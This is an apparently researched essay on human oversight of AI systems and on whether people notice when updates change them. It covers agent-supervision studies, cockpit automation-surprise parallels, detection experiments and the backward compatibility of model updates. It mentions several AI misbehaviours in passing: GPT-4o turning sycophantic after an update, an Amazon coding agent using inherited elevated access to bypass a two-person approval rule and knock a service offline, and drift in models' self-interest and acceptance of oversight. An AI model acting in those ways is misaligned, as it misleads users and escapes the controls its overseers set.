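Kaplan produced the drift himself, in small models, so his results do not show how often developers' updates cause similar drift. He chose to measure self-interest and acceptance of oversight after a preliminary run had found the clearest shifts there, although he wrote new questions for the main experiment. In that preliminary run, the average over seven traits did not change, which suggests that a single overall safety score can hide a change in one trait.

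### How people supervise agents

Overseers of agents can check only some of the agents' work, whereas chatbot users can read each answer before acting on it. Several studies from 2026 describe how overseers deal with this limit.

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw agents by setting limits before the agent started, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so oversight may differ at other workplaces.

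*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment on how well such checking works. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that returned correct code, code with a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw the evidence but misread it.

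People who use agents seem to know they have this weakness. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents departing from what their users expected, and sorted these failures into 23 categories. They presented examples to 73 experienced users, who considered the more severe failures harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not. However, these ratings are opinions about how noticeable failures are, and people cannot report failures they missed.

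Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 published incidents and identified 12 ways in which interaction between people and agents breaks down. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent worked mostly alone. But with more autonomous agents, the cases included actions that nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one case, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

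None of these studies changed an agent partway through to see whether its overseers kept up, so they mostly document ordinary inattention and the difficulty of checking. One way to separate these from the effects of change is to ask whether the same overseer, making the same checks, would have caught the earlier version's errors. If so, the change is at fault; otherwise, the checks were already inadequate. A developer who skims every file was never checking well enough, but one who skims only the database code, because the old version wrote it reliably, may miss new errors there after the agent changes.

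The two problems also make each other worse. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* examined the agent's work at first, then stopped once it was doing well. That may be sensible while the agent stays the same, but the less he checks, the longer a decline will go unnoticed. The Claude Code users, by contrast, noticed that the tool had got worse but had no explanation for it, and some blamed themselves.

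### Do the cockpit lessons apply?

Each of Woods and Sarter's three conditions for automation surprise supplies one premise of the argument for applying the cockpit research to AI:

1. Deployed AI systems change what they do without an immediately preceding instruction from their overseers.
2. Overseers' mental models of these systems have gaps.
3. The systems give overseers weak feedback about what they are doing and will do next.

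If all three are true, overseers of AI should often be surprised as pilots were, and discover the problem from its consequences.

There is good evidence that deployed AI systems change without any request from their users. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights, Anthropic altered Claude Code, and Fable's classifiers redirect requests to another model. Developers can avoid unexpected changes to the weights by calling a snapshot, an identifier for one fixed model version. But a snapshot would not have prevented the server faults of 2025, and people who use a chatbot through its app often can't choose one.

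The second premise is probably true, but the support for it is less direct. Sarter and Woods asked twenty pilots questions with known answers and counted the mistakes. None of the studies of agents tested people this way. They show people relying on shortcuts that sometimes fail, but people may take these shortcuts because they lack knowledge or because they have decided to save time. Some interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said they knew they were not checking properly. It is also unclear how many of the gaps in knowledge arose because the system changed, and how many because people never understood it.

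Whether feedback is weak depends on the layer. A Fable user who sees a notice and a label naming Opus gets clearer feedback than the 737 pilots got about their modes, but someone whose chatbot gets new weights or a new system prompt may see only different answers. With agents, feedback can be plentiful but hard to use. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them.

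The argument is therefore strongest for unannounced changes to weights, prompts and servers, and weakest for labeled switches between models. The GPT-4o and Claude Code episodes fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because both became public after users complained, and an update that surprised nobody would not have drawn complaints.

### What has no counterpart in the cockpit

Degani's method for finding mode problems needs a complete list of the machine's states, which can be made even for an aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, or every way it might fail, because developers design agents to handle tasks they have not specified. An analyst can still list the states of the layers around the model, such as which model Fable's user is on or which of its few effort levels Claude Code is using. The method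 could find mode problems in those settings, but it could not predict what the model will write.

A deeper difference is that AI systems have no complete manual. Boeing's engineers wrote the rule that MCAS followed, so the company could have told pilots about it. OpenAI could not have warned users that GPT-4o was about to become sycophantic, because it did not know. Its evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good. A few expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Anthropic tested its new prompt line for several weeks without finding the damage. Disclosing known changes would still help, but a developer often knows what it did to a system without knowing how the system will now behave.

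Wang and colleagues emphasize that the research on mode errors concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas agents serve ordinary people who describe open-ended tasks in everyday language. Trained pilots lose track of their automation, and untrained users may well know even less about what their systems are doing. But many users of AI have hours to review a draft, while the crew at Strasbourg had less than a minute, and a bad draft does no harm until someone uses it. This advantage is smallest with agents, which can delete a file before an untrained overseer has looked at anything.

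Finally, flight automation is built to respond identically to the same inputs in the same state. If an aircraft fails to level off, the pilot can infer that the mode, the settings or the equipment differs from what he believed. A language model can give different outputs for the same input and state, so a probability P_v(y | x, s) for each possible output y describes it more accurately than a single output f_v(x, s). An overseer then needs to know how often each kind of answer occurs, which takes many more observations than learning what a lever does at 64 knots. One strange answer could come from an update, a different state, or random variation in an unchanged system.

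## Whether people notice that an AI has changed

The changes to GPT-4o and Claude Code became known through complaints, so they can't show how often people miss a change. To measure that, researchers have to change a system themselves and then question the people using it.

### Swapping one face-recognition model for another

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, ran such an experiment with a task from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people identify soldiers in old photographs. The user submits a portrait, a face-recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides whether any shows the same person. The researchers used two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021. On the study's 20 portraits, the newer model retrieved more of the correct matches (average recall of 0.76, against 0.54) and returned fewer candidates, about 20 per portrait instead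 of 378.

The 252 participants, recruited online, each worked through eight trials. In each trial, the software picked one of the two models at random, without showing which. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial. To help them, the screen showed the number of results and the waiting time for both trials, along with the accuracy ratings they had given. They made 1,764 of these judgments and got 48.87 percent right.

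| | Participant said "changed" | Participant said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
| Model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

The table shows that participants tended to say "changed" whether or not the model had changed. Mohanty and colleagues instead conclude from the 56.98 and 38.38 percent figures that participants were better at identifying changes than at recognizing when the model stayed the same.

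Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from a general leaning toward one answer. It compares the hit rate H, here the share of real changes that people reported, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of unchanged pairs that they called changed. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A person who reported 69 percent of changes and raised false alarms on 31 percent of unchanged pairs would score about 1. The participants' pooled score was

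d′ = z(0.5698) − z(0.6162) ≈ 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12.

Taken literally, the negative score means that people were slightly more likely to report a change when there was none than when there was one. But the gap is small, and each person made seven judgments that may not be independent, so it is safer to treat the score as zero. Pooling the judgments could also hide a few participants who were good at the task. The percentages imply that about 56 percent of the pairs were real changes, so someone who answered "changed" every time would have been right more often than the group.

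The task was hard partly because the photographs also varied between trials. The older model returned 849 candidates for one portrait and 4 for another. For seven of the 20 portraits it returned fewer than 40, which is within the newer model's range. A sudden drop in the number of results might be due to a new model or only to a different portrait. Overseers at work have the same difficulty because their cases vary from day to day and they expect the results to vary too.

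The experiment made a change easier to notice than it would be in real life, because it asked participants after every trial whether something had changed. It also made noticing harder, because the participants had no earlier experience with either model and eight trials gave them little chance to form a mental model that could become outdated.

### Benefiting from a change without noticing it

Participants did respond to the quality of the results. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model's accuracy 33.6 on average and the older one's 18.3, without knowing which was which. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the newer model. But believing that the model had changed barely affected how they worked.

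In this experiment, participants' recall, the share of correct matches in the search results that they identified, rose from 56.05 to 62.64 percent with the better model (p = 0.0028). The other two measures of performance did not improve. When participants declared a match, they were right about 81 percent of the time with either model, and when the results contained no correct match, they wrongly picked one about as often with both. The researchers had predicted a general improvement, so they called the gain in recall marginal and left it out of the paper's summary, where they reported "no measurable improvement in performance."

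The gain of 6.6 percentage points would still be statistically significant after correcting for running three tests. However, the test treated every search as independent even though each person made eight, so it may overstate the certainty.

The users' recall figure also leaves out the newer model's main advantage, because it counts only the correct matches that the model had already put in the list. Multiplying each model's recall by its users' recall gives an estimate for the whole process. People using the older model would find about 30 percent of the correct matches (0.54 × 0.56), and people using the newer one about 48 percent (0.76 × 0.63). These figures are approximate because the averages come from different sets of photographs.

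So a silent update, one the developer does not disclose with a named version and date, can help people who never notice it. But the software in this experiment chose models at random, so roughly half of the real changes went from the better model to the worse one, and participants had no reliable way of knowing that either.

### Ten users who knew about the change

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten regular users of the website. They could switch between results labeled "old model" and "new model" but knew nothing else about the difference. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. Users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19.

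The users knew exactly when the model changed, but they disagreed about what was different. One thought the new model focused on hairstyle, another on facial hair, and a third on the eyes and the shape of the nose. One suspected that it had begun to read writing on the photographs. Two found the old model slower. Both models took the same time to return results, but the old model returned a longer list, which takes longer to look through.

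Ten enthusiasts are too few to show how common such theories are, but their diaries show that users can learn from a label that a system has changed and still have incompatible ideas about how. A user who believes the new model reads inscriptions might, without good reason, trust it more on an inscribed portrait.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Participants in the photograph experiment never learned whether their matches were correct. They lacked ground-truth feedback, which tells a person whether a system's output was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters.

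In each of their four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI model the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows the share of participants the AI advisor persuaded on that last question.

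| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (263 decisions) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied less on an advisor that had been wrong. The advisor's record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent in Experiment 3 could easily be chance. That experiment is the best comparison because the researchers assigned feedback at random. Persuasion was lower there because the researchers chose a last question that each participant had answered correctly and confidently. The percentages in the table exclude the half of Experiment 3's participants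 who saw only a one-line hint, with no conversation. Experiment 4 added human advisors, who persuaded 51 percent of people after a perfect record and 45 percent after a mixed one.

One group of 24 people in Experiment 1 experienced something close to an unannounced decline. Their advisor had been right four times, and feedback had confirmed it each time, giving them more reason to trust it. On the fifth question, it argued for a false answer and persuaded 96 percent of them. They were unsure of that question to begin with, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Feedback couldn't protect them because it came only after they had answered.

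People sometimes spotted bad advice even without feedback. In the conversations about the first four questions of Experiment 3, the advisor persuaded 81 percent of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, but only 48 percent when it argued for a false one. Yet people whose advisor was always wrong trusted it as much on the last question as everyone else trusted theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A developer might likewise reject an agent's bad edit but still trust it with the next file.

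These results probably exaggerate how helpless people are in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and participants' own answers were no better than chance. The advisor was also trying to persuade them, whereas an updated system usually makes its new mistakes without arguing for them. And participants could not run an experiment or look anything up, while a developer can run the code. But many overseers find out late or never whether the system was right. For example, a company that uses one to screen job applicants never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

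### Beliefs that stay put

Feedback helps only if people use it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured whether they do. In the study, 240 people worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials per task. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time on grammar checking, 60 percent on travel planning, and 90 percent on questions about pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

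Switching tasks affected users much as an update would, because the same assistant suddenly became much more or less accurate. People carried over some of their old expectations. Those who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, their reported beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

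*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at these 7,200 trials. The reported belief did not change after 67.3 percent of them. The average response to feedback was 0.494 of the Bayesian amount, but it was 0.949 among the reports that did change. The apparent partial learning was therefore a mixture of many reports that stayed the same and a minority that changed almost as much as they should have.

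The higher figure comes from selecting the trials on which a report changed, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start. People may also change their belief without changing their report, because they round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by two points. But Biswas and colleagues found that participants who never changed a report in 30 trials were wrong about the AI's accuracy by about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task. The others began with a similar error and reduced it to 21 points.

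Even someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly could be slow to notice that an AI system has changed. The rule gives each new case less weight as cases accumulate, which makes sense if the system stays the same. Suppose an overseer has checked 200 cases and found 10 errors, a rate of 5 percent. An update then doubles the true rate to 10 percent, and the next 100 cases contain 10 more errors. If she pools all the cases, she has 20 errors in 300, so her estimate is 6.7 percent. With 2,000 earlier cases at the same 5 percent rate, it would be only 5.2 percent. The more experience she has with the old version, the longer her estimate will lag, unless she knows when the system changed and can start counting again.

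### How many cases an overseer has to check

Now suppose she does know the date of the update and counts only the cases that follow it. She knows that the old error rate, p₀, was 5 percent, and she wants to find out whether it has risen to p₁, 10 percent. She will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real doubling. The usual approximation for the number of cases she needs is

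n ≈ [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Her error rates give (0.359 + 0.252)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 150 cases. In that many cases, she would expect seven or eight errors from the old version and 15 from the new one. With far fewer cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

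She has to find out whether the output was correct in each of the 150 cases. If she verifies v cases per working day and the developer makes a change of this size every T working days, she will confirm a change before the next one arrives only if v × T is at least 150. Otherwise her mental model goes out of date faster than she can correct it.

| Verified cases per working day | Time to reach 150 |
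|---|---|
| 1 | 30 weeks |
| 3 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 3 weeks |
| 50 | 3 days |

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. At that pace, an overseer would need to verify three cases a day to detect a doubled error rate before the next update. The three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came about three weeks apart, which would require verifying ten cases a day. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o four days after it started releasing it, so an overseer would have needed to verify about 50 cases a day to detect a doubling within that time. Not all of these updates doubled an error rate, but they show how often a popular product can change.

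Whether such checking rates are realistic depends on the work. A developer who receives 20 changes a day from an agent and thoroughly tests one in ten needs 15 weeks to check 150 of them. For a doctor who learns the outcome of two cases a week, reaching the same number takes almost a year and a half.

The figure of 150 is also optimistic. If the overseer doesn't know the old error rate and has to estimate it from a sample, she needs about 340 verified cases from each version. If she misses half of the errors in the cases she checks, she needs about 310 after the update. Missing errors is a realistic worry, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* overlooked silent defects. If she doesn't know when the update happened, she has to keep testing for a change, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Once she detects that the error rate rose, she still has to find where the new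 errors occur, which is hardest when an update breaks things the old version did well.

### Rare and severe errors

When errors are rare, the number of verified cases needed to detect a doubling of the error rate is roughly 8 divided by the old rate. Detecting a rise from one error in 1,000 to two in 1,000 takes about 8,000 cases, or more than three years at ten cases per working day.

Those 8,000 cases would contain about 16 errors. A doubling from 5 percent also takes about 15 errors to detect, so the overseer has to see roughly the same number of failures however rare they are. That may be acceptable when the failures are misplaced commas, but if each one deletes a customer's database, no overseer will wait for that many.

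An overseer can learn little about such errors from a clean record. If 150 verified cases contain no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 2 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A failure that happens once in 1,000 cases would probably not appear in a sample that small.

A single failure can be strong evidence of a change if the old version almost never failed in that way. The Seattle driver's car had handled the junction without trouble for months, so he could tell from one failure, rather than 150 commutes, that it had changed, though only after the failure had happened.

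### What makes a change easier to see

The change in the driver's case was easy to detect because it was large and confined to one place. Suppose an update raises a system's error rate from 5 to 30 percent on one-fifth of its tasks and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the overall rate doubles to 10 percent. An overseer who counts all errors together still needs about 150 cases to detect the change. If she counts errors on the affected kind of task separately, she needs only about 14 cases of that kind. But she has to choose the right categories beforehand, and each additional category brings more false alarms.

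Repeating the same test cases also makes changes easier to notice. In the photograph experiment, one portrait produced 789 results with the older model and 17 with the newer one. Anyone who submitted that portrait to both models would easily notice the difference. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it can't show whether the system has improved.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that put the same questions to several chatbots every day, which exposed a probable silent change in one of them in September 2026. On six days, the model called Sonnet 5 usually gave August 2026 as its knowledge cutoff instead of January. On those days its comments were also about 16 percent longer and its scores for proposed reforms were lower. In the middle of this period, the stated cutoff and the length of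 the comments both returned to normal for one day. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but a chance error would be unlikely to come and go together with its writing style. The most likely explanation is that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name, which someone using the chatbot for ordinary work would have had almost no way to notice.

Announced updates can change an AI's behavior just as clearly when it is tested on fixed cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), successive versions of several AI models graded the same essays. Strictness shifted in all five comparisons, as the researchers had expected, but agreement with the reference grades also clearly changed in four, which they had not expected. In one family of models, agreement rose with one update and fell with the next, so a user could not have predicted the second update's effect from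 the first.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found that side-by-side demonstrations chosen to show the largest difference helped people tell whether an update had done good or harm.

Long experience with a system might make people more sensitive to changes, but it can also produce false alarms. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzes an online community of people who have relationships with AI companions and know their companions' habits well. In 22 percent of the discussions about models, members reported that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version was the same. Some may have been reacting to ordinary randomness, and others to real changes that the version name didn't reflect. No one can tell which without a record of how the companion responded to the same test cases over time.

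### Professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers who spent about an hour on tasks that were not part of their job. Professional overseers could be better or worse at noticing changes. A radiologist sees thousands of similar images, knows what a plausible answer looks like, and can ask colleagues whether they have noticed anything odd. But a long record of good results makes her slower to revise her beliefs, and she may rarely learn how a case turned out.

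The little evidence on expertise is discouraging. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly but were no better at resisting the advisor. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring willingness to think hard were somewhat better at resisting. However, the participants were students and few had advanced knowledge, so the result on expertise is weak evidence about specialists.

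In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms with help from a simulated AI. After each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. Trust distorted their decisions despite their medical training and the immediate feedback. But the simulated AI followed the same rules throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether doctors would notice a change.

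A direct test would replace the model partway through several months of professional use, include cases whose answers the researchers already know, and have a comparison group whose model stays the same. Without that group, a high rate of reported changes could mean that professionals notice changes, or only that they tend to say "changed," like the people matching Civil War portraits.

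## Why a more accurate AI can make the human-AI team worse

Updating an AI system can make the human-AI team worse even when the new version is more accurate, because people may not notice that the system has changed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who uses a system that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital soon after discharge. The predictions help her decide whom to enroll in a costly support program. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients.

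The developer then installs a version that makes fewer than half as many errors and is right 98 percent of the time, but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know where the new errors are, so she may now make the wrong decision for some of the patients on whom she trusts the system most.

### What counts as a compatible update

Software engineers call a new version of a program backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's habits. Let f₁ and f₂ be the old and new versions of the system. Let t(x) mean that the user trusts the system on input x, and let A(x, u) mean that u is the right action for x. An update is locally compatible with this user if, for every x,

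t(x) and A(x, f₁(x)) together imply A(x, f₂(x)).

In other words, the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. The doctor's update fails this test. A globally compatible update meets a stricter condition that leaves out the user:

A(x, f₁(x)) implies A(x, f₂(x)).

Such an update keeps every correct answer the old version gave, so it suits any user's habits. Few real updates do this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score:

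C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Researchers who study language models often report 1 − C instead, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. They call each of these errors a negative flip.

### Learning when to trust Marvin

To test whether compatibility matters to people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which paid workers judge whether objects are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. The worker can accept the answer, earning 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 cents if it is wrong, or use a "compute" option that always finds the right answer but earns nothing.

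The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognize a defective object. But workers could learn when Marvin erred. Marvin might, for example, be wrong only about blue squares. Marvin was 80 percent accurate at first. At that accuracy, accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

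The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For one group of workers, Marvin kept making errors on the same kind of object. A second group received a compatible update that narrowed the errors, perhaps from all blue squares to small blue ones. For the third group, the update caused errors on objects that Marvin had previously classified correctly.

Workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, while compatible updates improved their results. Scores rose as people learned Marvin's errors, then leveled off. The update disrupted them, and then they leveled off again.

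Relearning was probably easier in the game than in most jobs, because workers saw the result of every decision and the error pattern involved only two or three visible features. Hatherley argues that unexplained updates cause the most trouble for people who know a system well and are confident in it, and the workers had only 75 rounds of experience, compared with the doctor's year. On the other hand, the workers had no knowledge of their own to check the predictions against, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient may spot a bad prediction even if she misunderstands the system.

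### What old habits cost

The figures below use the game's payoffs to illustrate how much a user can lose from an incompatible update. They are not results from the experiment. They assume a user who knows exactly which cases the old version gets wrong, checks those, and accepts the rest.

| | Old version | New version, errors all inside the old ones | New version, errors all where the old one was right |
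|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility score | | 1 | 0.81 |
| Cents per round with the old habits | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Cents per round after relearning | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With the old version, she accepts 80 recommendations in every 100 rounds and earns 4 cents on each, an average of 3.2 cents a round. In the last column, she still accepts the same 80 cases, but 15 of them are now wrong. She earns 260 cents on the other 65 and loses 240 on the 15, which leaves 20 cents, or 0.2 cents a round. She also keeps checking 20 cases that no longer need it.

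A score of 0.81 is the lowest possible for these two accuracies, although it may look high. A version that errs on 15 cases in 100 can fail on at most 15 of the 80 that its predecessor got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would be about 0.85. A compatibility score therefore means little without the accuracies of both versions.

The score C needs to be higher when a wrong acceptance loses more relative to what a correct one earns. If a correct acceptance earns g and a wrong one loses l, following the old habits earns more than checking everything only while C is above l ÷ (g + l). In the game, this threshold is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. If a wrong acceptance lost 99 times as much as a correct one earned, C would have to exceed 0.99.

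Relearning restores the benefit of the update, but that benefit is small compared with what she loses before she relearns. She earns 3 cents less than before the update in each round she spends on her old habits, and only 0.2 cents more in each round after relearning. She needs 15 rounds after relearning to make up for each round spent on her old habits, and she may spend many rounds on them. Solomon and colleagues cite research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

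### Ordinary retraining loses old answers

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether standard training methods produce compatible updates. They compared models trained on 200 examples with new ones trained on 5,000. The table gives the compatibility scores for two kinds of model, averaged over 500 runs.

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will commit another crime | 0.72 | 0.53 |
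| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in the hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

All six new models performed better overall than the ones they replaced. But the worst got 60 percent of its predecessor's correct answers wrong, and all six compatibility scores fall below the game's threshold of 0.80. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the full version of the study, concludes that current learning algorithms do not produce compatible updates. These scores may be unusually low, because the jump from 200 training examples to 5,000 is much larger than a typical update to a mature product.

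A retrained model can get cases wrong that the earlier version got right, even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The second model kept 94.5 percent of the first one's correct answers. This share, a measure of compatibility, often falls significantly when developers add large amounts of noisier data, even as accuracy rises.

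Srivastava and colleagues add a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. It matters most for very accurate systems. Suppose the old version gets 990 cases in 1,000 right and the new one gets 995, but its five errors are all new. The compatibility score is 0.995 and the second measure is 0, because all five errors are in cases that users have learned not to check. In the credit-risk test, the second measure was 78.3 percent, so about a fifth of the second model's errors were new.

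Software, like people, can depend on a model's old behavior. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that uses a text-recognition model to read receipts and then searches them for fake company names such as "G00gle llc." An update improves the model overall but makes it read zeros as the letter O. The fraudulent receipts now appear to come from Google, so the search misses them.

### Penalizing new errors

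A developer can train a new version to avoid such losses. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the correct answers. The usual loss takes no account of what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L(x, y, f₂) + λ · 1[f₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, f₂).

Here y is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses λ. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong.

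Raising λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the three prediction tasks, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later gains reduced it more. A developer could therefore often release a more compatible version with almost no loss of accuracy, but full compatibility would require a larger loss.

The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Both methods did worse than penalizing new errors. The old model was less accurate and its confidence scores were unreliable, so copying its probabilities limited the new model's performance.

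### Compatibility in language models

Compatibility remains a problem for language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models from four developers. The table converts the results into compatibility scores.

| Update | Multiple choice | School math | Harder math | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
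| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the new Mistral model was 1.8 percentage points more accurate on the harder math problems but failed 248 of the 449 that its predecessor had solved. These were small models, released between late 2023 and early 2025, and Sheng and Lu tested them without a separate reasoning phase. Today's leading models may fail fewer of the problems their predecessors solved, if only because a model that gets nearly everything right fails few problems of any kind.

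Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the answers lost in updates were ones the old model had been unsure of. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers would be lost, so an overseer could not have protected herself just by distrusting its less confident answers.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) developed a training method to reduce these losses. They take an updated model already trained for a particular task and train it further, one word or word fragment at a time. They keep the model close to the ordinary new version where it predicts the next word or fragment correctly, and move it toward the old version where it doesn't.

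The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. Llama 1 and Llama 2 each got about 73 percent of one multiple-choice test right, but Llama 2 got 14 percent of the questions Llama 1 had answered correctly wrong. The extra training cut that share by 40 percent, raising the compatibility score from 0.86 to 0.92. Accuracy also rose to almost 80 percent, perhaps because the final model combined what the two versions had learned.

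This is encouraging for products with frequent small updates, whose users gain little from each new version and have the most to lose from disruption. But the method has to be repeated for every task. Neither Echterhoff and colleagues nor Sheng and Lu had people work with the models, so the evidence that compatibility improves human decisions still comes mainly from the game with Marvin.

Another approach is to keep the old version running and use it for some requests. Sheng and Lu sent the 10 percent of requests that looked riskiest to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another, and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The old model corrected some of the new model's errors but also replaced some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

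A system that declines to answer when unsure can also fail on questions it used to get right, because it may withhold a correct answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for withholding answers according to how many correct answers would be lost.

### Scoring free text

The compatibility score requires marking each answer as right or wrong. Sheng and Lu could do this by comparing the final number in a math solution with the correct one, or by running a program against tests. This is harder to do for a summary or a letter, which has no single correct version.

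Echterhoff and colleagues score each summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary, then count how often the new version scores lower than the old. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose slightly, but 49 percent of the summaries scored lower. About half would score lower even if the two versions were equally good. The researchers therefore also report the average size of the declines, which helps separate a ruined summary from one with a few different words.

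An AI model can grade the texts instead, provided it judges both versions fairly. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives some reassurance. On a set of math problems, judges trained on newer, stronger responses graded older ones almost as well as judges trained on the older responses. The tester should use the same version of the judge throughout, since updates can change how strictly a judge grades.

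For some purposes, what a system decides to do matters more than its exact wording. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring how often two versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person, or authorizing an action. This measure would reveal that a customer-service system had begun approving refunds it used to pass to staff. It would miss a change from good advice to bad, and some of the changes it finds will be improvements.

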